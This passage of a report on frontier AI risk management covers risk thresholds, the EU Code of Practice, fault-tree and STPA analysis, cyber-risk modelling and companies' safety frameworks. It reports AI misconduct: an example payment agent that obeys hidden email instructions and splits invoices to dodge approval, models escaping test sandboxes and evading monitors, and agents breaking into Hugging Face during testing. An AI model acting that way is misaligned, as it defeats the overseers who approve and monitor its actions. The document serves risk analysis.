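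There is still a good argument for the condition. Almost any product used by hundreds of millions of people will contribute to more than 50 deaths over its lifetime, as cars and ladders do. If a law added those deaths together, every popular chatbot would count as a potential catastrophe. With the condition, the term "catastrophe" applies only to events that could overwhelm a hospital system or bankrupt an insurer.

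The California statute would be easier to apply if it defined "incident". If an AI agent used one software flaw to extort $1 million from each of 2,000 firms over a month, a prosecutor could call this a single incident with a $2 billion loss, because one agent ran one campaign. The developer's lawyers could call it 2,000 incidents, because there were 2,000 victims, and the statute's definitions don't settle which count is right.

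### The EU's list of disruptive effects

The EU's Code of Practice has no such figures. Appendix 1.2 of its safety chapter lists six "contributing characteristics". One of them, dependence on capability, largely restates what makes a risk a frontier risk. The other five describe how a harm unfolds, which a count of casualties does not measure.

A risk is "reach-dependent" if it increases with how widely the model is used. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one of every 100,000 conversations about health. With 1,000 such conversations a day, it makes the mistake about once every three months. With 100 million, it makes the mistake 1,000 times a day, although its error rate is the same.

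"High velocity" means the risk can materialize rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". For instance, a model might find a flaw in a widely used email server and write a working attack the same afternoon. If the developer needs a week to write a fix and customers take another month to install it, most of the damage happens before the fix is in place.

Some risks are "compounding or cascading", meaning they can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. For example, criminals could use one model's hacking ability to steal the weights of a second model that is good at biology, then remove its refusals. The cyber risk would then have led to a biological one, and a company that assessed each separately might have rated both as tolerable.

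Under the Code, a change is irreversible if it is permanent or would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to remedy. An engineered animal disease that became established in wild birds would qualify, because nobody can vaccinate or round up the birds. A bank robbery usually would not, since an insurer can replace the money.

The last characteristic, "asymmetric impact", applies where a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm. For example, two people might use a model to lock the computers of 400 hospitals. Causing harm on a large scale usually takes a large group, which gives societies some protection because some members refuse, talk or make mistakes. A model that replaces the other members of the group removes that protection.

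These descriptions capture real differences that the American figures miss. A $1.2 billion loss that insurers reimburse within a year is above the state threshold, while an $800 million loss that permanently ruins a region's fisheries is below it. But the Code doesn't weight the characteristics or specify how many a risk must have. Two careful providers could agree about a harm's speed and reach but disagree about whether it belongs on the list, and without a figure they might not know exactly what they disagree about.

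### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A severity line defines how bad an outcome has to be, but not how likely it may be before a developer should hold back. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm together. For example, a model might be allowed to add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. A capability threshold instead describes an ability, such as enabling a novice to make a known pathogen, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it.

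Older safety-critical industries set limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". For risks between those two levels, safety engineers follow the general principle that operators should reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

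A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 90 million hours in 30 years. At the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour, a given type of fatal failure has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time. Engineers can work toward this limit because they know the parts, laboratories can run those parts until they break, and airlines have decades of records.

Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues criticize. A model's capability shows that a harm is possible, but the probability of that harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. When a threshold isn't linked to a concrete scenario, they argue, it is harder to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

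Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds because they express what people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a company's decisions. They recommended using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

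An invented calculation shows the difficulty. To check a model against the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, an analyst needs at least three numbers:

- the number of serious attempts a year, perhaps between 0.1 and 10
- the chance of success that the model adds to each attempt, perhaps between 0.01% and 1%
- the share of successful attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, perhaps between 1% and 30%

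Multiplying the low values gives 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or one added attack in 10 million years. The high values give 10 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.03 a year, or one added attack about every 33 years. The answers differ by a factor of 300,000, and the limit lies between them. Better testing would only partly close this gap, because it mainly improves the estimate of the second number, the added chance of success. If experiments narrowed that chance to between 0.1% and 0.3%, the high and low answers would still differ by a factor of 9,000, with the limit still between them.

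An analyst can also run the same arithmetic backwards, using a risk threshold to guide a capability threshold. Suppose the analyst assumes that there is one attempt a year and that 5% of successful attempts cause mass casualties. The model may then add at most 0.0001 / (1 × 0.05) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, to the chance of success. Biologists can discuss what sort of help would have that effect, and testers can look for it. The assumptions are still guesses, but writing them down lets others challenge them. If intelligence agencies later reported ten attempts a year, the permitted addition would fall to 0.02 percentage points, and the capability threshold should be lowered too, even though the model had not changed.

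The comparison with aviation has limits of its own. An attacker can look for whatever the developer failed to test, whereas a turbine blade can't adapt to its inspections. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. A limit per conversation would allow more total harm as a product became popular, and a developer could meet a limit per model by dividing the same risk among several models.

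### Who states a probability?

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's Code requires providers to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be qualitative. A provider can call a likelihood "low", where an aviation regulator would want a number. Providers must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and justify their choice. They can base the tiers on capabilities, propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A company can therefore follow the Code without ever publishing what probability of harm it considers too high.

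OpenAI has used that freedom. In its governance framework, it says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. It also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But its published tiers describe what a model can do and give no probabilities. An outsider can ask whether a model has reached a tier, but can't tell from the tiers whether OpenAI's risk estimate was above or below its limit.

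Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap. Ziosi and colleagues describe work that ties capability thresholds to quantitative risk tiers and to models of particular harm scenarios, much like the backwards calculation above. Raman and colleagues proposed thresholds in 2025 for a wider set of harms, including deception, discrimination and socioeconomic damage. Yeung objected that such harms are hard to express in the terms of risk management, and it is unclear what a one-in-a-million limit on discrimination would mean.

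Someone also has to decide whose tolerance for risk the number should reflect. Test results can't determine what chance of a thousand deaths is acceptable, and most of the people who would bear the risk don't profit from the model. Choi and Rogers therefore want the public to have a say in the criteria, and Schuett and colleagues suggest panels with several groups of stakeholders. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered it an open problem to define acceptable risk from frontier AI in a way meaningfully tied to harm.

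## How are possible risks found before a model is tested?

A developer has to list the risks its model might pose before it can decide how much of each risk to accept. Testers design their tests around this list, so a risk that nobody thought of may go untested. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure for drawing up the list, and engineers in older industries have developed several methods that can help.

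### The Code's procedure

The developer first lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. Under the European Commission's text, it starts with the five areas named in the legal definition of systemic risk, which include public health and fundamental rights. It has to take account of past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It should also extrapolate current trends, so the list can include risks from things models can't quite do yet. For the model behind the building firm's payment agent, one candidate would be mass invoice fraud using emails with hidden instructions.

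The developer then examines each risk's characteristics, such as how fast it unfolds or how hard it is to reverse, and its sources. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances as possible sources. Besides hacking skill and access to tools, these include less obvious sources such as a model's ability to recognize a test, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the number of people who use the product. Invoice fraud has a source in each group: the model can operate a payment page, it tends to obey strangers, and it has access to a bank account with little supervision. Listing these separately helps because each suggests a different remedy. The developer could train the model to ignore instructions in emails, or the vendor could take away its access to the account.

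Next, the developer keeps the candidates that meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Invoice fraud might qualify if only the most capable models could run a firm's accounts unsupervised and thousands of firms relied on them. It would be harder to include if older models did the same job and were just as easy to fool. The four risks that every signatory must assess go straight onto the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

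Finally, the developer writes scenarios for every risk on the list. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to the developer, as long as they are "appropriate". The developer has to base its risk models on these scenarios, and its testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the scenarios describe. A company whose scenarios include only amateurs can therefore test less thoroughly than one whose scenarios include a professional gang.

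A developer must complete the full process before putting a model on the European market, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process, which CSET describes as a loop that ends only when every identified risk is acceptable. Following the Code still isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

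### Lists, records and experts

The easiest way to find possible risks is to use a taxonomy, an organized list of known kinds of risk. An analyst goes down the list and asks whether the new model could cause each one. This helps analysts avoid missing obvious risks, but a taxonomy contains only what its compilers thought of. Listing risks separately can also lead analysts to miss combinations, such as a theft of model weights that leads to a biological attack.

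Incident records supply real cases, and with enough of them an analyst can estimate how often something happens. They can't help with harms that have no precedent, and they are incomplete even for common crimes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found such gaps when they gathered data on cyberattacks for the research group SaferAI. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. The available figures also vary widely. One security company put the average ransom payment at $2.73 million in 2024, and another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025.

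Experts can fill some of these gaps, but a lone expert may be confidently wrong, and opinion in a meeting can drift toward the view of whoever speaks first. A Delphi study is designed to avoid both problems. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons, the group discusses the answers, and then everyone answers again in private. In the version that Murray and colleagues used, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The method still misses whatever the whole group overlooks, and experts who all learned from the same past attacks may agree closely on a wrong answer.

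### Tracing how a harm could happen

Threat modelling turns a named risk into a sequence of steps. An analyst can start with an attacker and work forward, or start with a catastrophe and work back. Meta's safety framework takes the second approach. For one outcome, an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, it describes how the attack might run and which abilities the model would need, so that testers can look for them. But real attackers may take different steps. If an analyst assumes that a gang must write its own malware, and the gang buys some instead, a test of malware writing reveals little about the danger.

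Fault trees and event trees, which nuclear engineers have long used, allow for several routes. A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Take the event "the building firm pays a fraudster". It requires that somebody change the supplier's bank details AND that nobody check them. The details can change because the agent obeys a hidden instruction OR because the fraudster logs in with a stolen password. Suppose the chance of the first is 2% a year, the chance of the second is 1%, the two are independent, and half of all changes go unchecked:

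- Details change: 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298
- The firm pays the fraudster: 0.0298 × 0.5 = 0.0149, or about 1.5% a year

Someone who studied only the agent would miss the risk from the stolen password, which would remain at 0.5% a year for the firm even if the vendor made the agent immune to hidden instructions.

An event tree runs forward from a single starting event and branches according to whether each defense works. If 1,000 fraudulent emails arrive and a spam filter stops 900, 100 reach the agent. If the agent obeys 5 of these and the owner catches 4, one fraud succeeds. Both kinds of tree cover only the branches someone has drawn. They also tend to represent an accident as a series of failures, although harm can occur when every part works as intended.

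Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws the system's control structure, meaning who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks how it could be dangerous. It might be missing when it's needed, be given when it shouldn't be, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause each of these problems.

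In the building firm, the owner controls the agent by approving payments above $10,000. An analyst who asked how a larger payment could go out without approval might notice that the agent can split a $12,000 invoice into two payments of $6,000. The approval rule, the agent and the bank would all have worked as designed, but the owner would still have lost control of the payment. STPA is well suited to loss of control because it can find failures of this kind. It gives no probabilities, though, and it depends on a correct drawing of the control structure. The developer of a general-purpose model can draw its own company's structure but not those of the thousands of firms that will build products on the model.

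These methods all rely on someone anticipating the problem. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a working model without a fixed target and report whatever looks dangerous. The Code requires some open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behavior, and the developer can revisit its list of risks in light of the findings. What testers find depends on who they are and how long they have. A team without a chemist may not recognize a dangerous answer about chemistry, and testers can't discover in two weeks what a million people will do with a model over a year.

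### Why one hard step matters so much

Suppose an attack on a power plant takes four steps. The attackers have to get into the office network, reach the network that runs the machinery, take over the controls, and hold them long enough to do damage. With invented success rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the whole attack succeeds 1.25% of the time. An AI model could improve these odds in several ways:

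| Change | Calculation | Chance of success | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 1.25% | – |
| Third step rises to 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 5% | 4 times |
| First step rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.25% | 1.8 times |
| First step becomes certain | 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.5% | 2 times |
| All three easier steps rise to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 7.3% | 5.8 times |

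The third step is the bottleneck. Perfect help with it would multiply the attackers' chances by ten, while perfect help with one of the easier steps would at most double them. This is why developers tend to set capability thresholds at the hardest steps. A model that sometimes gets attackers past the plant's controls adds more to this danger than one that writes flawless emails to get them into the office network, even if the emails alarm people.

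The last row shows why testing only the bottleneck is not enough. A model that helps substantially with every easier step, but not with the hard one, helps the attackers more than the model that quadruples their success at the bottleneck. Bottlenecks also change. Once the third step succeeds 40% of the time, it is hardly more of an obstacle than the others, and a threshold that mentions only that step no longer covers most of what a better model could add.

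In practice, skilled attackers do better at every step, so multiplying the four average rates underestimates how often attacks succeed. Multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose half of the groups are experts, who succeed at each of the three easier steps 70% of the time and at the hard step 20% of the time. The other half are novices, who succeed at each easier step 30% of the time and never at the hard one. The average rates are still 50%, 50%, 10% and 50%, but the experts complete the attack 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 6.9% of the time and the novices never do. The overall success rate is therefore 3.4%, nearly three times the 1.25% found by multiplying the average rates.

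The remedy is to estimate how often attackers succeed at each step *given that they have completed the earlier ones*. In this example, the rate for the second step becomes 0.58 instead of 0.5, because experts make up a larger share of the remaining groups. Multiplying these rates gives the right answer without assuming independence. Predicting the effect of AI still requires care, because if a model gets novices past the hard step, more novices will reach the fourth step, and the success rate there may fall.

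### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built chains like this for nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how much AI adds to the damage. For each kind, they calculated

expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They sorted attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies, and combined these with different targets and methods. They kept realistic scenarios and preferred those with many past cases. They left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine they chose aren't a neutral sample for judging whether AI helps attackers in general.

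| Attacker level | Scenario | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
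| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | State espionage | Lower |

The calculation for ransomware against small firms shows how the model works. The researchers started with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 tactics that hackers use, and estimated each stage's success rate given success at the one before. Their best estimates included 65% for spreading through the victim's network, 90% for collecting its files and 80% for locking them. The whole chain came to 6.4%. For the damage, they assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack, and added $650,000 for recovery. With ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each, the expected loss is

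10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, they calculated that the criminals would earn about $210,000 per gang member before costs, which they considered plausible.

To include the effect of AI, the researchers linked each number in the risk model to one of two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers told experts the hardest task an AI system could complete, then asked how access to such a system would change values such as the number of groups or the chance of breaking in. They asked about systems with the best scores of October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and about a future system that could complete every task.

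The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. This took so much work that the human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

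The last stage was a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, and were higher still with the future system. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts mentioned bottlenecks in their reasoning. For large infrastructure, they judged that current AI couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to complete every test task probably could.

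### How uncertain are the estimates?

The simulated experts' estimates have very wide ranges. For ransomware against small firms, their most likely value for the number of criminal groups using late-2025 AI was 12, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of about 4 to 58. Their most likely value for the chance of breaking in was 66%, with a range of 18% to 93%.

The human and simulated experts also disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70% lower. Their estimates of success rates were closer, differing by 6% on average. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger. Since eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, Murray and colleagues think their results may be systematically too low. The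 human answers also had flaws. For example, one expert apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate a third as large.

The two decreases in the table may not be real. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original calculation, which lowered the average wherever the original range had a long upper tail. Phishing shows the largest increase, but that result is also uncertain because neither test measures the ability to deceive people, which is most of what phishing requires.

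Murray and colleagues also left out improvements in defense and assumed that attackers could get around an AI system's safeguards, both of which push the estimates up. But their method can also underestimate risk because it can't handle an entirely new kind of attack, which has no existing number of attackers or attempts to multiply. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. A model like this is more useful for locating disagreements. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may not realize that one expects 12 criminal groups and the other expects 58.

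### How well do developers do this?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the commitment is exemplary, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked every score.

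| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
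| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

In risk identification, companies did worst at searching for unforeseen risks. Nine scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar dangers and don't explain why they leave out others. OpenAI's first framework did better here because it set up a workstream for new categories of risk and described its own list as almost certainly incomplete.

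Risk modelling was also weak. Meta scored highest, at 41%, for its threat scenarios. xAI came second, at 31%, and was the only company to set out a causal sequence, with five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of the two.

These scores measure written commitments, which can differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company may also do careful work that its framework never mentions. The graders were not fully independent, because they worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the approach behind the criteria.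 They disclosed the link to G42 and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic's top score applies to a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. Its 33 indicators in six areas also include safety research and model cards. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. A one-point gap means little because the scoring involves so much judgment. The difference in method matters more, because under Stelling and colleagues' scoring Meta gained from its explicit threat scenarios and Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

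Developers have reasons for some of the gaps. Cohere leaves out self-replication and other autonomy risks because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory, so it doesn't attach a level of acceptable risk to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks that don't exist yet. It also warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

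Stelling and colleagues partly accept this defense. They call their standard aspirational and suggest that good methods for analyzing frontier risks may not have been invented, since even the best scores combined reach only 39% in that area. The defense is less convincing for the search for unforeseen risks, because methods for open-ended red-teaming already exist. Anthropic described its own in 2022. A company can also promise to look for new dangers every few months without knowing what it will find.

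## Which capabilities mark the danger, and where are the thresholds?

The twelve companies that have published safety frameworks mostly worry about the same few dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons, usually together with chemical ones, and ten list cyberattacks. The companies agree less about dangers that don't depend on a malicious user.

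| Danger | Companies that list it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, alone or with other weapons | All but Cohere | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | All but Cohere and Naver | 10 |
| Automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 5 |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | 2 |

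These counts depend a little on each company's labels. Cohere lists malware, which another company might file under cyberattacks, and OpenAI is missing from the fourth row because it keeps autonomous replication on its research list.

Only nine of the companies define capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA don't. Google DeepMind explains most clearly how to set one. Its staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and set the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its High level, and also during development for a model at its Critical level, even if it never plans to release that model.

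Companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and the company is rewriting the framework that contains them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that on 28 September 2026 the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. METR quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

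### Biological and chemical weapons

Companies worry about two kinds of attacker. One has some scientific training and wants to make a known agent, but lacks the practical skill. The other is an expert and wants to make a new one, for which hospitals would have no vaccine or treatment ready.

OpenAI has one threshold for helping novices and another for helping experts. A model reaches the first, High, if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make attacks by terrorist groups more likely and more frequent. A model reaches the second, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's top category, which includes smallpox and anthrax. OpenAI thinks the spread of that ability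 could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defenses.

A model also reaches Critical if somebody can connect it to laboratory equipment and have it complete the full cycle of engineering or synthesis without human involvement. In this case a known, regulated agent is enough, because the attacker would no longer need any laboratory skill.

Help for experts with known weapons came before either of these levels. METR cites OpenAI's finding that its 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, which OpenAI rated "medium" on the scale it used then. OpenAI later described its product deep research, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. This order makes sense because an expert can use partial advice and notice mistakes in it, while a novice can't tell which step went wrong and so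 needs advice that is complete and correct. Helping an expert with something new is harder still, since nobody has published a method for the model to use.

Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's current policy separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's earlier version 2.2 based the upper threshold on the attacker's resources instead. To reach it, a model had to substantially help a moderately resourced state program with its own expert teams. The case of a lone expert designing a new pathogen fits OpenAI's Critical definition well but fits the version 2.2 definition poorly.

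A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold does not refer to novices or known agents. It is closer to a limit on risk than a description of an ability, so anyone who applied it strictly would need the same uncertain estimates that a risk threshold requires.

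Other companies' wording looks similar at first, but differs on who gets the help and what they do with it:

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (version 2.2, since replaced) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it |
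| Microsoft, High | A "medium-skilled" person, such as one with a scientific education | Develop and deliver a known weapon |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person | Develop and deliver a known weapon |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Synthesize a viable pandemic agent |

OpenAI calls a science graduate a "novice", while Microsoft calls the same person "medium-skilled". Microsoft can therefore set a higher level for models that could help people with even less training succeed, and it ranks that danger equally with helping experts with highly dangerous new weapons. OpenAI has no separate level for untrained people. A model that both companies rate High could therefore be just below Microsoft's top level or far below it.

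In the last column, OpenAI's High threshold covers creating the threat but doesn't mention releasing it. A model that could guide a graduate through making an agent, without being able to help spread it, would cross OpenAI's threshold but not the one in Anthropic's version 2.2. OpenAI's choice is more cautious. It may also be easier to test, because laboratories can study how well people carry out safe procedures that resemble production but can hardly rehearse an attack.

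OpenAI prioritizes biology tests, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for chemistry as well. A general-purpose model is probably about equally good at both subjects, but this method could rate a model trained heavily on chemistry too low.

### Why nuclear and radiological threats are separate

The same tests don't work for all four kinds of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The two upper CBRN tiers in OpenAI's governance framework mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons out because of physical barriers and secrecy, which are also its reasons for keeping them on its research list.

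Text cannot supply the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon. Materials are a smaller obstacle for someone who wants to grow a microbe, so advice makes up a larger share of what they lack.

Secrecy makes testing harder. A company's testers can't grade a model's answer to a design problem if they don't know the solution, and staff who do know it may be unable to discuss it outside a secure setting. OpenAI therefore plans to work with national security officials, and would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model showed the ability.

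These reasons are much stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A device that scatters radioactive material doesn't need fissile material or a secret design, and hospitals and industry use suitable sources. OpenAI's research category puts "enabling the creation of a radiological threat" in the same entry as nuclear weapons. It would be useful to know why a company that can test whether its models help with chemical weapons can't do the same for radiological ones.

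### Cyberattacks

Many cyberattacks are limited by labor. Suppose a gang has four skilled hackers who each work 40 hours a week, and each attack takes one of them 40 hours. The gang can carry out four attacks a week. If a model takes over 36 of the 40 hours each attack requires, the gang can carry out 40. The attacks are no more sophisticated than before, and a company with good defenses might stop them all, but thousands of organizations with ordinary defenses now face ten times as many.

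A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI is concerned that this could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

The Critical threshold concerns targets that the gang could not have broken into at any speed. Again there are two ways to reach it:

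- The model finds previously unknown flaws, and writes working attacks for them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. Such an attack is called a zero-day exploit, because the software's maker has had no days to prepare a fix.
- Given only a general goal, the model devises a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carries it out from start to finish.

Installing updates promptly defends well against the 40 weekly attacks, but it doesn't help against a flaw nobody has fixed. OpenAI also says new methods are the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict. It fears that a person acting alone could use such a model against military or industrial systems.

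A further reason, specific to cybersecurity, is that a model good at attacking computers might escape the sandboxes, or closed-off computer environments, where OpenAI tests its models, and evade the software that monitors them. OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk. It therefore requires protection against misalignment before using a High cyber model widely inside the company, which it doesn't require for a High biology model. The concern became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.

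Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, without a formal threshold. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a cyber threshold similar to its biology one, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's two levels distinguish between many ordinary attacks and one extraordinary attack, which Google DeepMind's wording does not. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Refusing suspicious customers may be enough to limit the danger of many ordinary attacks, but the danger of an extraordinary one can arise inside the developer's own laboratory.

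OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how the Critical level works in practice. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had held back, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

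Whether this counts as the halt the framework describes depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI set new requirements and published a description of them, but it wrote them for this model in a matter of weeks, while development was partly under way. The framework contained no earlier standard that outsiders could compare them with. OpenAI can fairly answer that nobody could have designed good controls for such a model years in advance.

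### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous even if it hurts no one directly, because new abilities could arrive faster than people can test them and prepare safeguards. OpenAI warns that if this research accelerated greatly, its current oversight practices could become unable to identify and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

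Safety work can fall behind when development speeds up. Suppose each generation of models takes 20 weeks to develop, and testing it and preparing its safeguards takes 8 weeks. The company finishes the safety work on one generation well before the next arrives. If development takes only 4 weeks, the company will have built two more generations by the time it finishes testing the first. It can then release untested models, hold a growing backlog of them, or slow development, which is difficult if a rival doesn't.

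AI could probably speed up some safety work too, such as writing tests and reading through records of a model's behavior. But a trial in which students use a model in a laboratory would still take as long as its experiments take, and outside reviewers, courts and legislatures won't work five times faster because a company does.

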